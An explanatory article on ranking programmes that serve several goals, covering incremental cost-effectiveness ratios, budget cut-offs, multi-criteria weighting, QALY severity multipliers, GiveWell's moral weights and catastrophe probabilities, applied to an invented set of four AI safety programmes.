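# How to rank and fund programmes that have several goals

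## What does ranking programmes by cost-effectiveness involve?

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares programmes by how much of one outcome each produces per unit of cost. It is used mainly in health care, where a ministry or an insurer chooses among vaccines, screening, surgery and drugs, but any funder with more proposals than money faces the same choice. This includes foundations and governments that fund AI safety work, which aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Their programmes tend to serve several goals, but the method for a single goal comes first because the methods for several goals build on it.

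A cost-effectiveness analysis measures a programme's cost in money and its effect in other units, such as cancers found or deaths averted. A cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on both. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing shortlisted options in detail, and cost-effectiveness analysis where the benefits can't be valued in money. Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids the difficult step of valuing benefits in money, but it only works if every programme's effect is measured in the same units. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions*, by Marseille, Larson and colleagues, includes this requirement in its definition of the method. Health economists usually meet the requirement by measuring effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year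 in poorer health as a fraction of one, so a hip operation and a cancer drug can be compared on the same scale.

### Average and incremental ratios

The average ratio is a programme's total cost divided by its total effect. A programme that costs $1 million and prevents 50 deaths has an average ratio of $20,000 per death prevented. The incremental ratio sets the programme against some alternative, called the comparator, and divides the extra cost by the extra effect:

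incremental ratio = (cost of programme − cost of comparator) ÷ (effect of programme − effect of comparator)

The two ratios are equal if the comparator is to do nothing, at no cost and with no effect. They can differ greatly when the question is whether to expand a programme that is already under way.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) illustrates the difference with a case that Neuhauser and Lewicki published in 1975. The American Cancer Society was then recommending six successive stool tests for colon cancer. Each test detects 11 of every 12 cancers present. In a population of 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer, the first test finds 66 cases and the second finds 5.5 of the remaining six. The later tests find almost no more cases but still cost money, partly because healthy people with false positives need follow-up.

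| Number of tests | Cancers found in total | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per extra cancer found by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 71.5 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 71.9583 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | 71.9965 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | 71.9997 | $2,267 | $4,724,666 |
| 6 | 72 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

Someone who looked only at the averages would think six tests a bargain. But the sixth test adds $12,494 across the whole population and finds only about 0.0003 of a cancer, which is where the $47 million figure comes from. That figure assumes that a cancer missed by five tests is as likely as any other to show up on the sixth. Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed it in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*. Averages can still mislead in this way, whatever the exact figure.

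The incremental ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on the comparator. *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA* (Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, 2020) constructs three treatments for different diseases, each of which costs $30,000 and yields 0.8 QALYs. Compared with the existing treatment for its own disease, one costs $5,000 per QALY, another $20,000 and another $180,000. The $5,000 treatment looks good because it replaces something poor and expensive (0.4 QALYs for $28,000). The $180,000 treatment looks bad because it replaces something old, cheap and nearly as effective (0.7 QALYs for $12,000). Against one common comparator, all three cost $45,455 per QALY. A programme's rank on a list that mixes comparators therefore depends partly on what it replaces, and an analyst should ask whether current practice is itself worth having before using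 it as the baseline.

### The sorted list and the budget cut-off

Once every programme has a ratio, the funder sorts the list from the lowest cost per unit of effect to the highest and pays for programmes in that order until the money runs out. Health economists call the sorted list a league table. *Cost-effectiveness thresholds* (Thokala, Ochalek and colleagues, 2018) works through a hypothetical league table with a budget of £50 million and seven treatments, each compared with doing nothing.

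| Treatment | Cost | QALYs | Cost per QALY | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | £32m | 7,000 | £4,571 | 100% |
| T2 | £10m | 2,000 | £5,000 | 100% |
| T3 | £22m | 4,000 | £5,500 | 36% |
| T4 | £20m | 3,500 | £5,714 | 0% |
| T5 | £12m | 1,900 | £6,316 | 0% |
| T6 | £4m | 600 | £6,667 | 0% |
| T7 | £3m | 400 | £7,500 | 0% |

T1 and T2 together cost £42 million. The remaining £8 million pays for 36% of T3, which adds 1,454.5 QALYs if a treatment's effect is proportional to the share funded. The total is 10,454.5 QALYs, the most that £50 million can buy from this list.

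The cut-off is the cost per QALY of the last treatment that receives any money, which here is T3 at £5,500. An extra £1 million would go to T3 and buy about 182 more QALYs. A new treatment is worth funding if it costs less per QALY than the cut-off. For example, if a new treatment costs £5.2 million and yields 1,000 QALYs, moving that sum from T3 loses about 945 QALYs, so the health service gains about 55. This test works only near the present budget, in this case between £42 million and £64 million. If the new treatment needed more than the £8 million now going to T3, it would also take money from T2, which costs less than £5,200 per QALY.

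Some health systems instead fix a cut-off in advance and adopt every programme that falls below it. As Sacristán and colleagues point out, the two rules agree only if the total cost of those programmes happens to equal the budget.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, gave an early general statement of the rule. Let project *i* have benefit *bᵢ* and cost *cᵢ*, and let *sᵢ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of it that the agency funds. The agency wants the largest possible sum of *sᵢbᵢ* while the sum of *sᵢcᵢ* stays within the budget. The solution is a "critical ratio" λ. The agency funds in full every project whose *bᵢ/cᵢ* is above λ, funds none of those below it, and spends what is left on a fraction of the project that sits exactly at λ. (Their ratio is benefit over cost, the reciprocal of cost per QALY, so here the best projects have the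 highest numbers.)

In their example the budget is 70. Projects 1 to 5 have benefits of 20, 60, 100, 40 and 30 and costs of 20, 30, 40, 10 and 40, so their ratios of benefit to cost are 1, 2, 2.5, 4 and 0.75. The agency funds projects 4 and 3 in full, at a cost of 50, and spends the remaining 20 on two-thirds of project 2. The total benefit is 180. No other allocation gives more, because the whole budget is spent and any change has to move money from a project with a ratio of at least λ to one with a ratio of at most λ. Each unit moved loses at least as much benefit as it gains.

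### When the list gives the best answer

That argument assumes several things about the projects. One is that they are divisible, so that the agency can buy two-thirds of one. Often they are not, as with a scanner. If the health service in the £50 million example has to take each treatment whole or not at all, the best it can do is T1, T2, T6 and T7, which produce 10,000 QALYs and cost £49 million. T6 and T7 have the worst ratios, but they are chosen over T3, T4 and T5 because they fit within the remaining budget.

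*Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* (Dakin and Tsiachristas, 2024) connects this to the knapsack problem in mathematics, which involves packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. Working down a sorted list is a "greedy algorithm" for that problem, because it takes the best-looking item at each step without comparing combinations. In the paper's example, with 23 treatments that the health service must adopt whole, a computer search over combinations found a set that produced more QALYs than the sorted list did. The search rejected some treatments with ratios under £20,000 per QALY and accepted others with higher ratios. However, the health service in the example was short of operating-theatre hours as well as money, so indivisibility is only part of the explanation.

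Returns must also be constant, so that half the money buys half the effect. The stool tests are far from meeting this condition. One solution is to list each scale of a programme separately. *Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* describes the usual steps: grouping the coverage levels of each intervention, sorting them by cost, dropping any level that costs more and achieves less than another, and calculating the cost-effectiveness ratio of each remaining level relative to the one before it.

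Ranking also requires programmes to be independent, so the effect of one must not depend on whether another is funded. For example, a test that finds a disease early can make the treatment for it work better, and the cost-effectiveness ratio of each then depends on whether the funder also chooses the other. Thokala and colleagues advise using optimisation methods that model such interactions.

The remaining condition is that programmes are judged on one outcome, since each *bᵢ* in the formula is a single number. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that the Treasury does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios, even where analysts have turned benefits into money.

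### Objectives, measures and weights

An objective is a result that the funder values and that a programme can advance. A measure is the scale on which the funder records progress towards it. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), written for British officials, gives the example of a crisis-response service whose objective is to "maximise system performance" and whose measure is the number of calls the system handles per hour. The guide calls a measure a "criterion". Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, prefer "attribute", and observe that choosing one also clarifies what the objective means.

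Some objectives have no natural scale, so an analyst may have to construct one, with a description for each level, or settle for a proxy. The guide's proxy for good transport links is distance to a trunk road, so a higher number is worse.

A weight is how much one objective counts relative to the others. Baltussen and Niessen (2006), in *Priority setting of health interventions*, define it as the value of moving from the bottom to the top of one scale, relative to the same move on the other scales. In their illustration, cost-effectiveness and whether a disease mainly affects the poor each have a weight of 40 out of 100, while the severity of the disease and the age of the patients have 10 each. Evidence can show where a treatment falls on each scale, but whether poverty should count four times as much as severity is a judgement about values. The Government Analysis Function therefore has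 subject experts assess how an option performs and decision-makers say how much that performance matters. The QALY list above needs no weights because health, measured in QALYs, is its only objective.

According to the guide, an objective must also state what the funder needs and leave open how to get it. "Maximise the number of trainers" fails this test because hiring trainers is only one way to increase training capacity. Likewise, "publish more evaluations of AI models" is an activity that helps to prevent harm, and preventing that harm is the objective.

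### Four kinds of AI safety work and an invented example

AI safety work falls roughly into four kinds. Misuse work is meant to stop people from using AI to cause serious harm, for instance by making a model refuse to help with a biological weapon. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Evaluation work tests what AI systems can do and how they behave. Governance work deals with the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that constrain AI development and use. These kinds overlap. For example, a test of whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen is evaluation work, but it is also useful for preventing misuse.

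Suppose that a funder has one proposal of each kind and wants to reduce three risks, which are misuse, loss of control of AI, and unaccountable concentration of power. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Unaccountable concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain power that no court, electorate or other institution can check. The numbers in the table are invented. Each effect is the percentage of a present risk that the programme would remove, compared with not funding it.

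| Programme (invented) | Cost | Misuse risk removed | Loss-of-control risk removed | Concentration-of-power risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | $4M | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| B: Alignment research | $6M | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| C: Evaluation | $3M | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| D: Governance | $5M | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of the risk, not percentage points. If the chance of a catastrophe from misuse were 1 in 100, programme A would cut it by 8%, to 0.92 in 100. Equal percentages in different columns may not be equally valuable, because the risks may differ in how likely they are and how much harm they would do.

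Funding all four programmes would cost $18 million, so a funder with less has to choose among them. A cost-effectiveness ratio uses only one effect, but each row of the table has three.

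## Why can one cost-effectiveness ratio not rank programmes with several goals?

A cost-effectiveness ratio uses only one effect, so the funder of the four invented programmes can compute a separate ratio for each risk. The table gives the percentage of each risk that a programme removes per $1 million, so higher numbers are better.

| Programme (invented) | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
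|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | 2.0 (1st) | 0 (4th) | 0.25 (3rd) |
| B: Alignment research | 0.17 (4th) | 1.0 (1st) | 0 (4th) |
| C: Evaluation | 1.0 (2nd) | 0.67 (2nd) | 0.67 (2nd) |
| D: Governance | 0.6 (3rd) | 0.6 (3rd) | 0.8 (1st) |

Each column correctly ranks the programmes for one goal, but the three rankings differ. A comes first on misuse, B on loss of control and D on concentration of power, while C comes second every time. A funder who cares about all three risks might still put C first, depending on how much it values a cut in one risk relative to a cut in another, which cannot be worked out from the costs and effects.

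The same conflict arises in real evaluations. Masset, Mascagni and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Complex Projects*, found only seven studies in low- and middle-income countries that had assessed the cost-effectiveness of programmes with outcomes in several domains. In one of them, Ahmed and colleagues compared four transfer schemes for poor women in Bangladesh by dividing the whole cost of each scheme by its effect on each outcome in turn. Two schemes were clearly the cheapest ways to reduce poverty, which the study measured by calories, income and the rate of extreme poverty. A different scheme was the cheapest way to give women more say over food and more access to loans, and Ahmed and colleagues did not name a best scheme overall.

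None of this matters to a funder with only one goal. *Comparative Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Inform Policy in Developing Countries* (Dhaliwal, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) sets out the method that J-PAL, a research centre at MIT, uses to compare anti-poverty programmes. An education minister who wants every child in primary school can count the full cost of a deworming programme against the school attendance it adds and ignore the health benefits. The Mexican government's cash transfers to poor families serve health, education and redistribution, so it probably would not want to judge them on only one of these. Dhaliwal and colleagues say they are not trying to help a prime minister choose between education and health. Like the education minister, a foundation set up solely to prevent misuse could rank programmes by the misuse column alone and fund A first.

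### Splitting the cost among the goals

One possible fix is to divide each programme's cost among its goals and compute the ratio for each goal from its share of the cost. Suppose the funder tries this for loss of control. B is almost entirely about loss of control, so the funder assigns its whole cost to that goal. C and D serve all three goals, so the funder assigns a third of each programme's cost to each goal.

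| Programme (invented) | Loss-of-control risk removed | Per $1M of whole cost | Cost charged to this goal | Per $1M charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: Alignment research | 6% | 1.0 | $6M | 1.0 |
| C: Evaluation | 2% | 0.67 | $1M | 2.0 |
| D: Governance | 3% | 0.6 | $1.67M | 1.8 |

B falls from first to last among the three programmes that reduce this risk, even though its cost and effects are the same as before. Only the way its cost is divided between the goals has changed. Because all of B's cost is now assigned to loss of control, its 1% cut in misuse risk appears to be free, which would put B ahead of A on misuse.

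Funders cannot buy anything at these prices. A funder who wants C's 2% cut in loss-of-control risk has to pay $3 million for it, whether or not it also cares about misuse.

Other rules for splitting the cost give different ratios. The funder could divide each programme's cost in proportion to the percentages it achieves, which gives C 2.33, D 2.0 and B 1.17 on loss of control. This seems fairer than equal thirds, but it gives a programme the same ratio on every goal it serves, namely the sum of its percentages divided by its cost. In effect, the funder has unknowingly given 1% of misuse risk the same weight as 1% of loss-of-control risk.

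Splitting the costs works in some cases. Dhaliwal and colleagues describe a scheme that pays families one sum for sending children to school and another for taking them to the doctor. An analyst can reasonably charge the school payments to education and the clinic payments to health, although overheads are harder to divide. According to Masset and colleagues, the method works only if each activity has a single outcome and no influence on the others. They found one study that used it, an evaluation of an Egyptian social fund that paid for schools, clinics, water, roads and small loans. The evaluators divided the health budget by the number of children's lives saved, although the roads probably saved some of those lives.

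Parker (1943), chief engineer of the Tennessee Valley Authority, was less worried about joint costs. The Authority's dams served navigation, flood control and electricity generation together. He argued that even a large change in how engineers allocate the common costs has a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total, so the final shares are roughly right under any method. But this holds only if much of the total cost clearly belongs to single purposes, as the cost of a lock belongs to navigation. In the invented example, the whole cost of C and D is split, so there is no fixed part to reduce the effect of changing the split.

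Dhaliwal and colleagues also describe a test for a programme as a whole. The programme is cost-effective if its cost can be divided among its outcomes so that it beats the best alternative for each one. They illustrate this with deworming, assigning half the cost to school attendance and half to health.

C passes this test. At A's rate, C's 3% cut in misuse risk would cost $1.5 million. At B's rate, its 2% cut in loss-of-control risk would cost $2 million, and at D's rate, its 2% cut in concentration-of-power risk would cost $2.5 million. The total is $6 million, but C costs only $3 million, so the funder can divide C's cost among the three goals in a way that beats all three rivals. The other programmes also pass. At the best rates available elsewhere, A's effects would cost $9.25 million, B's $9.5 million and D's $10.5 million, all well above what the programmes cost. The test is lenient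 here because it spreads the cost of the programme being tested over all its goals, but charges each rival's full cost to one goal. It can show that a programme is worth considering, but it can't rank four programmes that all pass.

### Comparing programmes without weights

A funder who would rather not set weights can use a cost-consequence analysis, which lists each programme's cost beside all its effects, each in its own units, without adding the effects together. The original table of the four programmes, with one column for cost and three for risk, is a small example.

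Marsh, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness in public health*, compare a cost-consequence table to a balance sheet. They report that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, supports using such tables for public health programmes, whose benefits often go beyond health. Researchers tend to choose a table when no single outcome is enough. *Improving Proactive Primary Health Care After Gestational Diabetes*, the protocol for an Australian trial in general practice, gives this reason for preferring a table to a single ratio. An analyst can also use a table alongside ratios. *Implementation of a national smoke-free prison policy* combines a cost-consequence table for the policy's wider effects with one ratio for second-hand smoke and another for QALYs.

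These tables are simple, and they leave the trade-offs to the decision-maker. Masset and colleagues doubt that they work well for many programmes and many outcomes, because readers then focus on whatever stands out or count how many columns each programme wins. In the example, C has a better ratio than any other single programme on two of the three risks. Someone counting wins would choose C without considering how much each win mattered. A's lead over C on misuse (2.0 against 1.0) would count the same as C's lead over D on loss of control (0.67 against 0.6), which a small error in the estimates could reverse.

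One kind of conclusion does follow from the table without weights. A programme dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and on cost, and better on at least one of them. A funder choosing between the two should take the dominant one, whatever weights it would have set. (If it can afford both, it may still want both.)

Masset and colleagues describe a case from Ecuador in which this test gave a partial answer. Hidrobo and colleagues ran a randomised trial of food, vouchers and cash, and calculated the cost of using each to raise five measures of food consumption and diet by 15%. Food did worse than both alternatives, so it was eliminated. Vouchers beat cash on all but one measure, so they did not dominate it. But the programme also aimed to empower women and ease tension between refugees and their hosts. The comparison left out both aims, and food might have done better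 on one of them. Dominance becomes rarer as analysts add objectives, because each one gives a losing programme another chance to be best at something.

Once we count cost, no programme dominates any other. A removes the most misuse risk, B the most loss-of-control risk and D the most concentration-of-power risk, while C is the cheapest. On effects alone, D would dominate C, because both remove 3% of misuse risk and D removes more of the other two risks. But C costs $2 million less.

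Comparing ratios doesn't eliminate any of the programmes either, although it nearly eliminates D. If the funder could spend $5 million on evaluation at C's rate, it would remove 5% of misuse risk and 3.3% of each of the other two risks. For the same money, D removes 4% of the risk from concentration of power and 3% of each of the others. The case for D over a larger C therefore depends on concentration of power and on whether a larger C would maintain C's rate.

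### The debate in health economics

Baltussen and Niessen argue that health ministries should change how they set priorities, mainly because their goals conflict. Ministries could already use evidence-based medicine to judge whether a treatment works, cost-effectiveness analysis to estimate what health it buys for the money, burden-of-disease analysis to identify which illnesses do the most harm, and equity analysis to see who benefits. But researchers had developed these tools separately, each around one criterion, with no advice on how to combine them. The criteria can conflict. For example, it costs more to reach marginalised people in remote areas, so a programme for them tends to be less cost-effective than one confined to cities.

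In their illustration, Baltussen and Niessen use a table to compare treatments on four criteria (cost-effectiveness, poverty, severity and age). They measure cost-effectiveness by the cost per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Treating childhood pneumonia costs $20 per DALY and is at least as good as the other treatments on every other criterion, provided that the ministry prefers to help the young, so it ranks first without any weights. Antiretroviral drugs for HIV cost $200 per DALY and plaster for simple fractures costs $50, but HIV is much more severe and is a disease of the poor, so neither treatment dominates the other. Baltussen and Niessen expect dominance to be rare in practice, and they recommend scores and weights instead.

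Evidence from Ghana also suggests that officials have several goals. Baltussen and others asked policy makers there to choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments, and inferred from the choices how much each feature counted. The estimated weights were 1.42 for cost-effectiveness, 1.25 for poverty reduction, 0.84 for helping the young and 0.38 for treating severe disease. Ranking treatments by cost per DALY alone would have left out most of what these officials cared about.

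Jit (2018), in *MCDA from a health economics perspective*, compares what three methods count and where their trade-offs come from. (MCDA is multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of methods that Baltussen and Niessen favour.)

| | Cost-effectiveness analysis | Benefit-cost analysis | Multi-criteria analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits counted | Health, and the economic effects that follow directly from changes in health | All benefits in principle, a subset in practice | All benefits that people consider important |
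| Result | Net cost relative to health gained | Benefits relative to costs, both in money | Several outcomes, which analysts can combine into one |
| Source of the trade-offs | A judgement by society, for example through a budget limit or a committee | Individuals' own preferences | Stakeholders or members of the public |

Jit treats multi-criteria analysis as an extension of cost-effectiveness analysis to several objectives. He notes that few countries decide on cost-effectiveness alone, since they also consider things like feasibility and health disparities. But he warns that a longer list of objectives makes it easy to count the same thing twice. An analyst who scores treatments on both disease burden and cost-effectiveness counts disease burden twice, because it is already an input to the cost-effectiveness figure. A funder of AI safety work would make the same mistake if it added "fewer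 AI-assisted biological attacks" as a separate objective alongside misuse risk.

Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018), in *Does MCDA Trump CEA?*, defend cost-effectiveness analysis and place much more emphasis on double counting. They object in particular to frameworks that score cost as a separate criterion alongside cost-effectiveness, which already includes it. Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues (2019), in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies*, later found that 25 of 35 studies using numerical scores and weights counted at least one criterion twice, and only 10 reported that a committee discussed the results. They blame how analysts have applied the method, not the method itself. Still, their advice is more cautious than Baltussen and Niessen's in 2006. They say a committee should always deliberate and should at least judge the options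 against an explicit table of criteria, with or without numerical weights.

The defenders also say that critics have attacked a position nobody holds. They regard cost-effectiveness as necessary but not sufficient for funding a treatment, and they say decision makers are free to choose what counts as a benefit. Economists have been working on ways to include the distribution of health in the analysis, for example. On this view, if a ratio omits something important, the remedy is to broaden the outcome it measures, and the funder can still rank by cost per unit. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* proposes a compromise that expresses multi-criteria scores as QALY-equivalents. However, Campillo-Artero and colleagues do not insist on a single number. They suspect that much of the precision in such summaries is spurious, and that a committee may do better when it can see the individual considerations.

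The defenders are right that a broad enough outcome would make the ratio usable again, but somebody has to decide how much each goal contributes to that outcome. Health economists did this for the QALY by asking people which states of health they prefer. To build a similar outcome for the four AI programmes, the funder would have to decide how large a cut in misuse risk is worth a 1% cut in loss-of-control risk, which is the same judgement it would need to set weights.

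## Can all the goals be converted into one unit?

Funders already convert different kinds of effects into a single unit. Governments use money, health agencies use life years, and some charities use weights they set themselves. Each unit depends on a judgement about value, which is easy to miss once people use the unit routinely.

### Money

A benefit-cost analysis needs a price for every effect. Market prices serve for many things, but nobody sells a lower chance of dying, so economists estimate what people would pay for one. GiveWell (2025), which researches charities for donors, describes the two usual methods. One is to see how much extra pay workers need before they will accept a more dangerous job. The other is to ask people what they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, such as 1 in 10,000. If the average answer were $1,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million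 to prevent one expected death among them. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies this method to the risk that AI causes human extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, society devotes a share *s* of its income to reducing the risk, and the best share satisfies

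*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the extinction risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption. Deliberately low values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give 1.8%. His full calculation assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best spending level is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

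The answer falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, or if the risk stays at 1% and a life is worth $5 million, because the model multiplies the two numbers. Disagreements about facts and values therefore have the same effect on the result. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but Stanford GSB (2026) reports that it was zero in about a third of the runs, where the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

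A money total also depends on several other judgements. People with less money can pay less for safety, so basing values on willingness to pay puts a lower value on preventing their deaths, unless the analyst uses one figure for everyone. The analyst also has to choose a discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits. US agencies have used rates from 2% to 7%. A benefit 50 years away keeps 23% of its value at 3%, but only 3% at 7%. Someone also has to decide whether to count people who are not yet born. Jones's main calculation leaves them out. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes even without any special concern for the distant future.

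The funder of the four invented programmes would find concentration of power harder to price than a catastrophe from misuse. Such a catastrophe would kill people, so the value of a statistical life gives at least a rough price for it. No wage or market price shows what people would pay to avoid living under a group that no court or electorate can check. The funder could survey people, but few have thought about the question, so the answers would be guesses. Leaving the effect out of the analysis would amount to valuing it at zero.

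### Health-adjusted life years

In its simplest form, the QALY treats a year of full health as equally valuable whoever receives it. NICE gives extra weight to severe diseases, multiplying the QALYs that a treatment adds by 1.2 or 1.7 if the patients stand to lose enough of their future health. These multipliers are still in use. *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* (Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, most of whom work at NICE) gives the same two numbers. *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024), updated in September 2026, explains how to calculate severity.

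NICE measures severity in two ways. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that patients lose over the rest of their lives, compared with people of the same age and sex. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a percentage of the QALYs they would otherwise have had. Patients qualify for the 1.2 multiplier if their absolute shortfall is 12 to 18 QALYs or their proportional shortfall is 85% to 95%, according to OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. Larger shortfalls qualify for 1.7, and NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher multiplier.

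Suppose that a disease leaves a group of 20-year-olds with 11 QALYs instead of 24. They lose 13 QALYs, or 54%, so they get 1.2 because of the absolute loss. Suppose that another disease leaves a group of 80-year-olds with 0.2 QALYs instead of 5. They lose only 4.8 QALYs, but this is 96% of what they had left, so they get 1.7. If a treatment costs £30,000 for each QALY it adds, the multiplier brings this down to £25,000 for the first group and about £17,600 for the second. (These patients and costs are invented.)

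Using both measures is a compromise between two views of fairness, since the first tends to favour the young and the second can favour the old. The size of the multipliers reflects a budget constraint as well as how much more the public cares about severe illness. When NICE accepts more expensive treatments for severe diseases, the health service has less money for everything else. NICE therefore compares the average multiplier across its decisions with the average under an earlier rule, which gave extra weight to treatments at the end of life. A board paper reports that the two averages are very similar, and that NICE would investigate if the new one fell below 1.10 for two consecutive quarters.

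A funder could count the deaths and injuries from an AI-assisted pandemic in QALYs. But unaccountable power can do great harm to people who stay healthy, and QALYs would not measure most of that harm. The funder could add another multiplier, but it would have to choose the number itself.

### Moral weights

GiveWell chooses and publishes conversion rates, which it calls moral weights. The unit is the value of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. Preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3 units. Preventing the death of a newborn is worth 84 units, of a five-year-old 134, and of a forty-year-old 86.

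These weights make it possible to rank different kinds of outcomes. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives rough estimates of what a $10,000 donation might do, and the table shows those estimates multiplied by the weights. The table assumes that the children saved from malaria are between one and four years old, for whom GiveWell's weight is 127.

| What $10,000 might do | Weight for each | Total |
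|---|---|---|
| Double the consumption of 15 people for a year | 1 | 15 |
| Correct clubfoot for 8 children | 30 | 240 |
| Prevent 2 children's deaths from malaria | 127 | 254 |

The malaria programme scores only slightly higher than the clubfoot programme, and the order depends on the weight given to preventing a child's death. In early 2019 that weight was 48, which GiveWell had based mainly on its staff's personal values. If the weight were 48 instead of 127, and the clubfoot weight stayed at 30, the malaria programme would score 96 and clubfoot would rank first. GiveWell changed the weight after it paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued preventing deaths, especially of young children, more highly than its staff had. It later used a survey of about 70 large donors to adjust the weights by age.

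GiveWell says it is not satisfied with this approach, which it describes as a series of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. The weights greatly affect its grants. It funds few programmes that aim mainly to raise incomes, and doubling the weight on consumption would bring some of them above its funding bar. In January 2025 it recommended a $299,083 grant for new research on how people in low-income countries make these trade-offs (GiveWell, *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*).

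Other funders use different rates. In an earlier statement of its method, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, valued a DALY at $100,000, or two natural-log units of income. Doubling one person's income for a year adds 0.69 of a unit, so a DALY is worth about 2.9 years of doubled income. This is close to GiveWell's 2.3, although the two funders define the health loss slightly differently.

The advantage of moral weights over the other two methods is that anyone can see the number and change it. They could also cover concentration of power, since the funder can assign a weight without a market price or a clinical measure. However, while GiveWell can survey people about child deaths and poverty, which many of them have seen, nobody has experienced a loss of control of AI.

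### Catastrophe probability

A funder that wants to avoid weights might measure how much each programme lowers the chance of any catastrophe, usually in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). It then needs an estimate of each current risk. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 2% from misuse, 5% from loss of control and 3% from concentration of power, that at most one of them can happen, and that all three would be equally bad. These figures and the programmes are invented.

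Programme A removes 8% of the misuse risk. Since that risk is 2%, or 200 basis points, the gain is 16 basis points. A also removes 1% of the 300 basis points of risk from concentration of power, which adds 3 basis points and brings its total to 19. The same calculation gives 32 for B, 22 for C and 33 for D. The last three columns of the table show each programme's total divided by its cost, for three estimates of the loss-of-control risk.

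| Programme (invented) | Basis points removed, if loss of control is 5% | Per $1M at 5% | Per $1M at 20% | Per $1M at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | 19 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.75 |
| B: Alignment research | 32 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 1.33 |
| C: Evaluation | 22 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 4.67 |
| D: Governance | 33 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 4.20 |

At an estimated risk of 1%, A leads narrowly and B is last. At 5%, C comes first, followed by D, B and A. At 20%, B comes first and A last. The programmes' costs and percentage effects are the same in every column, so only the risk estimate changes the ranking. C leads for any estimate between about 1.1% and 11%, but published estimates of AI risk vary about as widely. Jones uses 1% as his baseline for extinction from AI and considers values up to 2%. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

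A funder that assumes the outcomes are equally bad is also using moral weights, all equal to 1. If it thinks that loss of control is 5% likely but would be four times as bad as either of the others, it gets the same figures as in the 20% column. If it gives concentration of power a weight of 0, as it might if it counted only deaths, C and B tie at 5.3 and D falls to third with 4.2. D would come first only if the risk from concentration of power were above 8.5%, or if that outcome were nearly three times as bad as the others.

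Some people have tried to put a price on one basis point of existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before it was published, collects figures from several sources. These include $1.6 million to $4 million from the default settings of one model, $100 million to $1 billion from one person's gut feeling about available grants, and $20 billion from Open Philanthropy.

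Much of this spread arises because the figures measure different things. NunoSempere points out that a basis point can be worth far more than it costs. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. A funder choosing among programmes that reduce existential risk should similarly ask how cheaply it can buy a basis point. He estimates a price that funders should be eager to pay by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. The invented programme C would cost about $136,000 per basis point, roughly 40 times less, so its effects should not be taken as realistic.

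### Research years and other intermediate units

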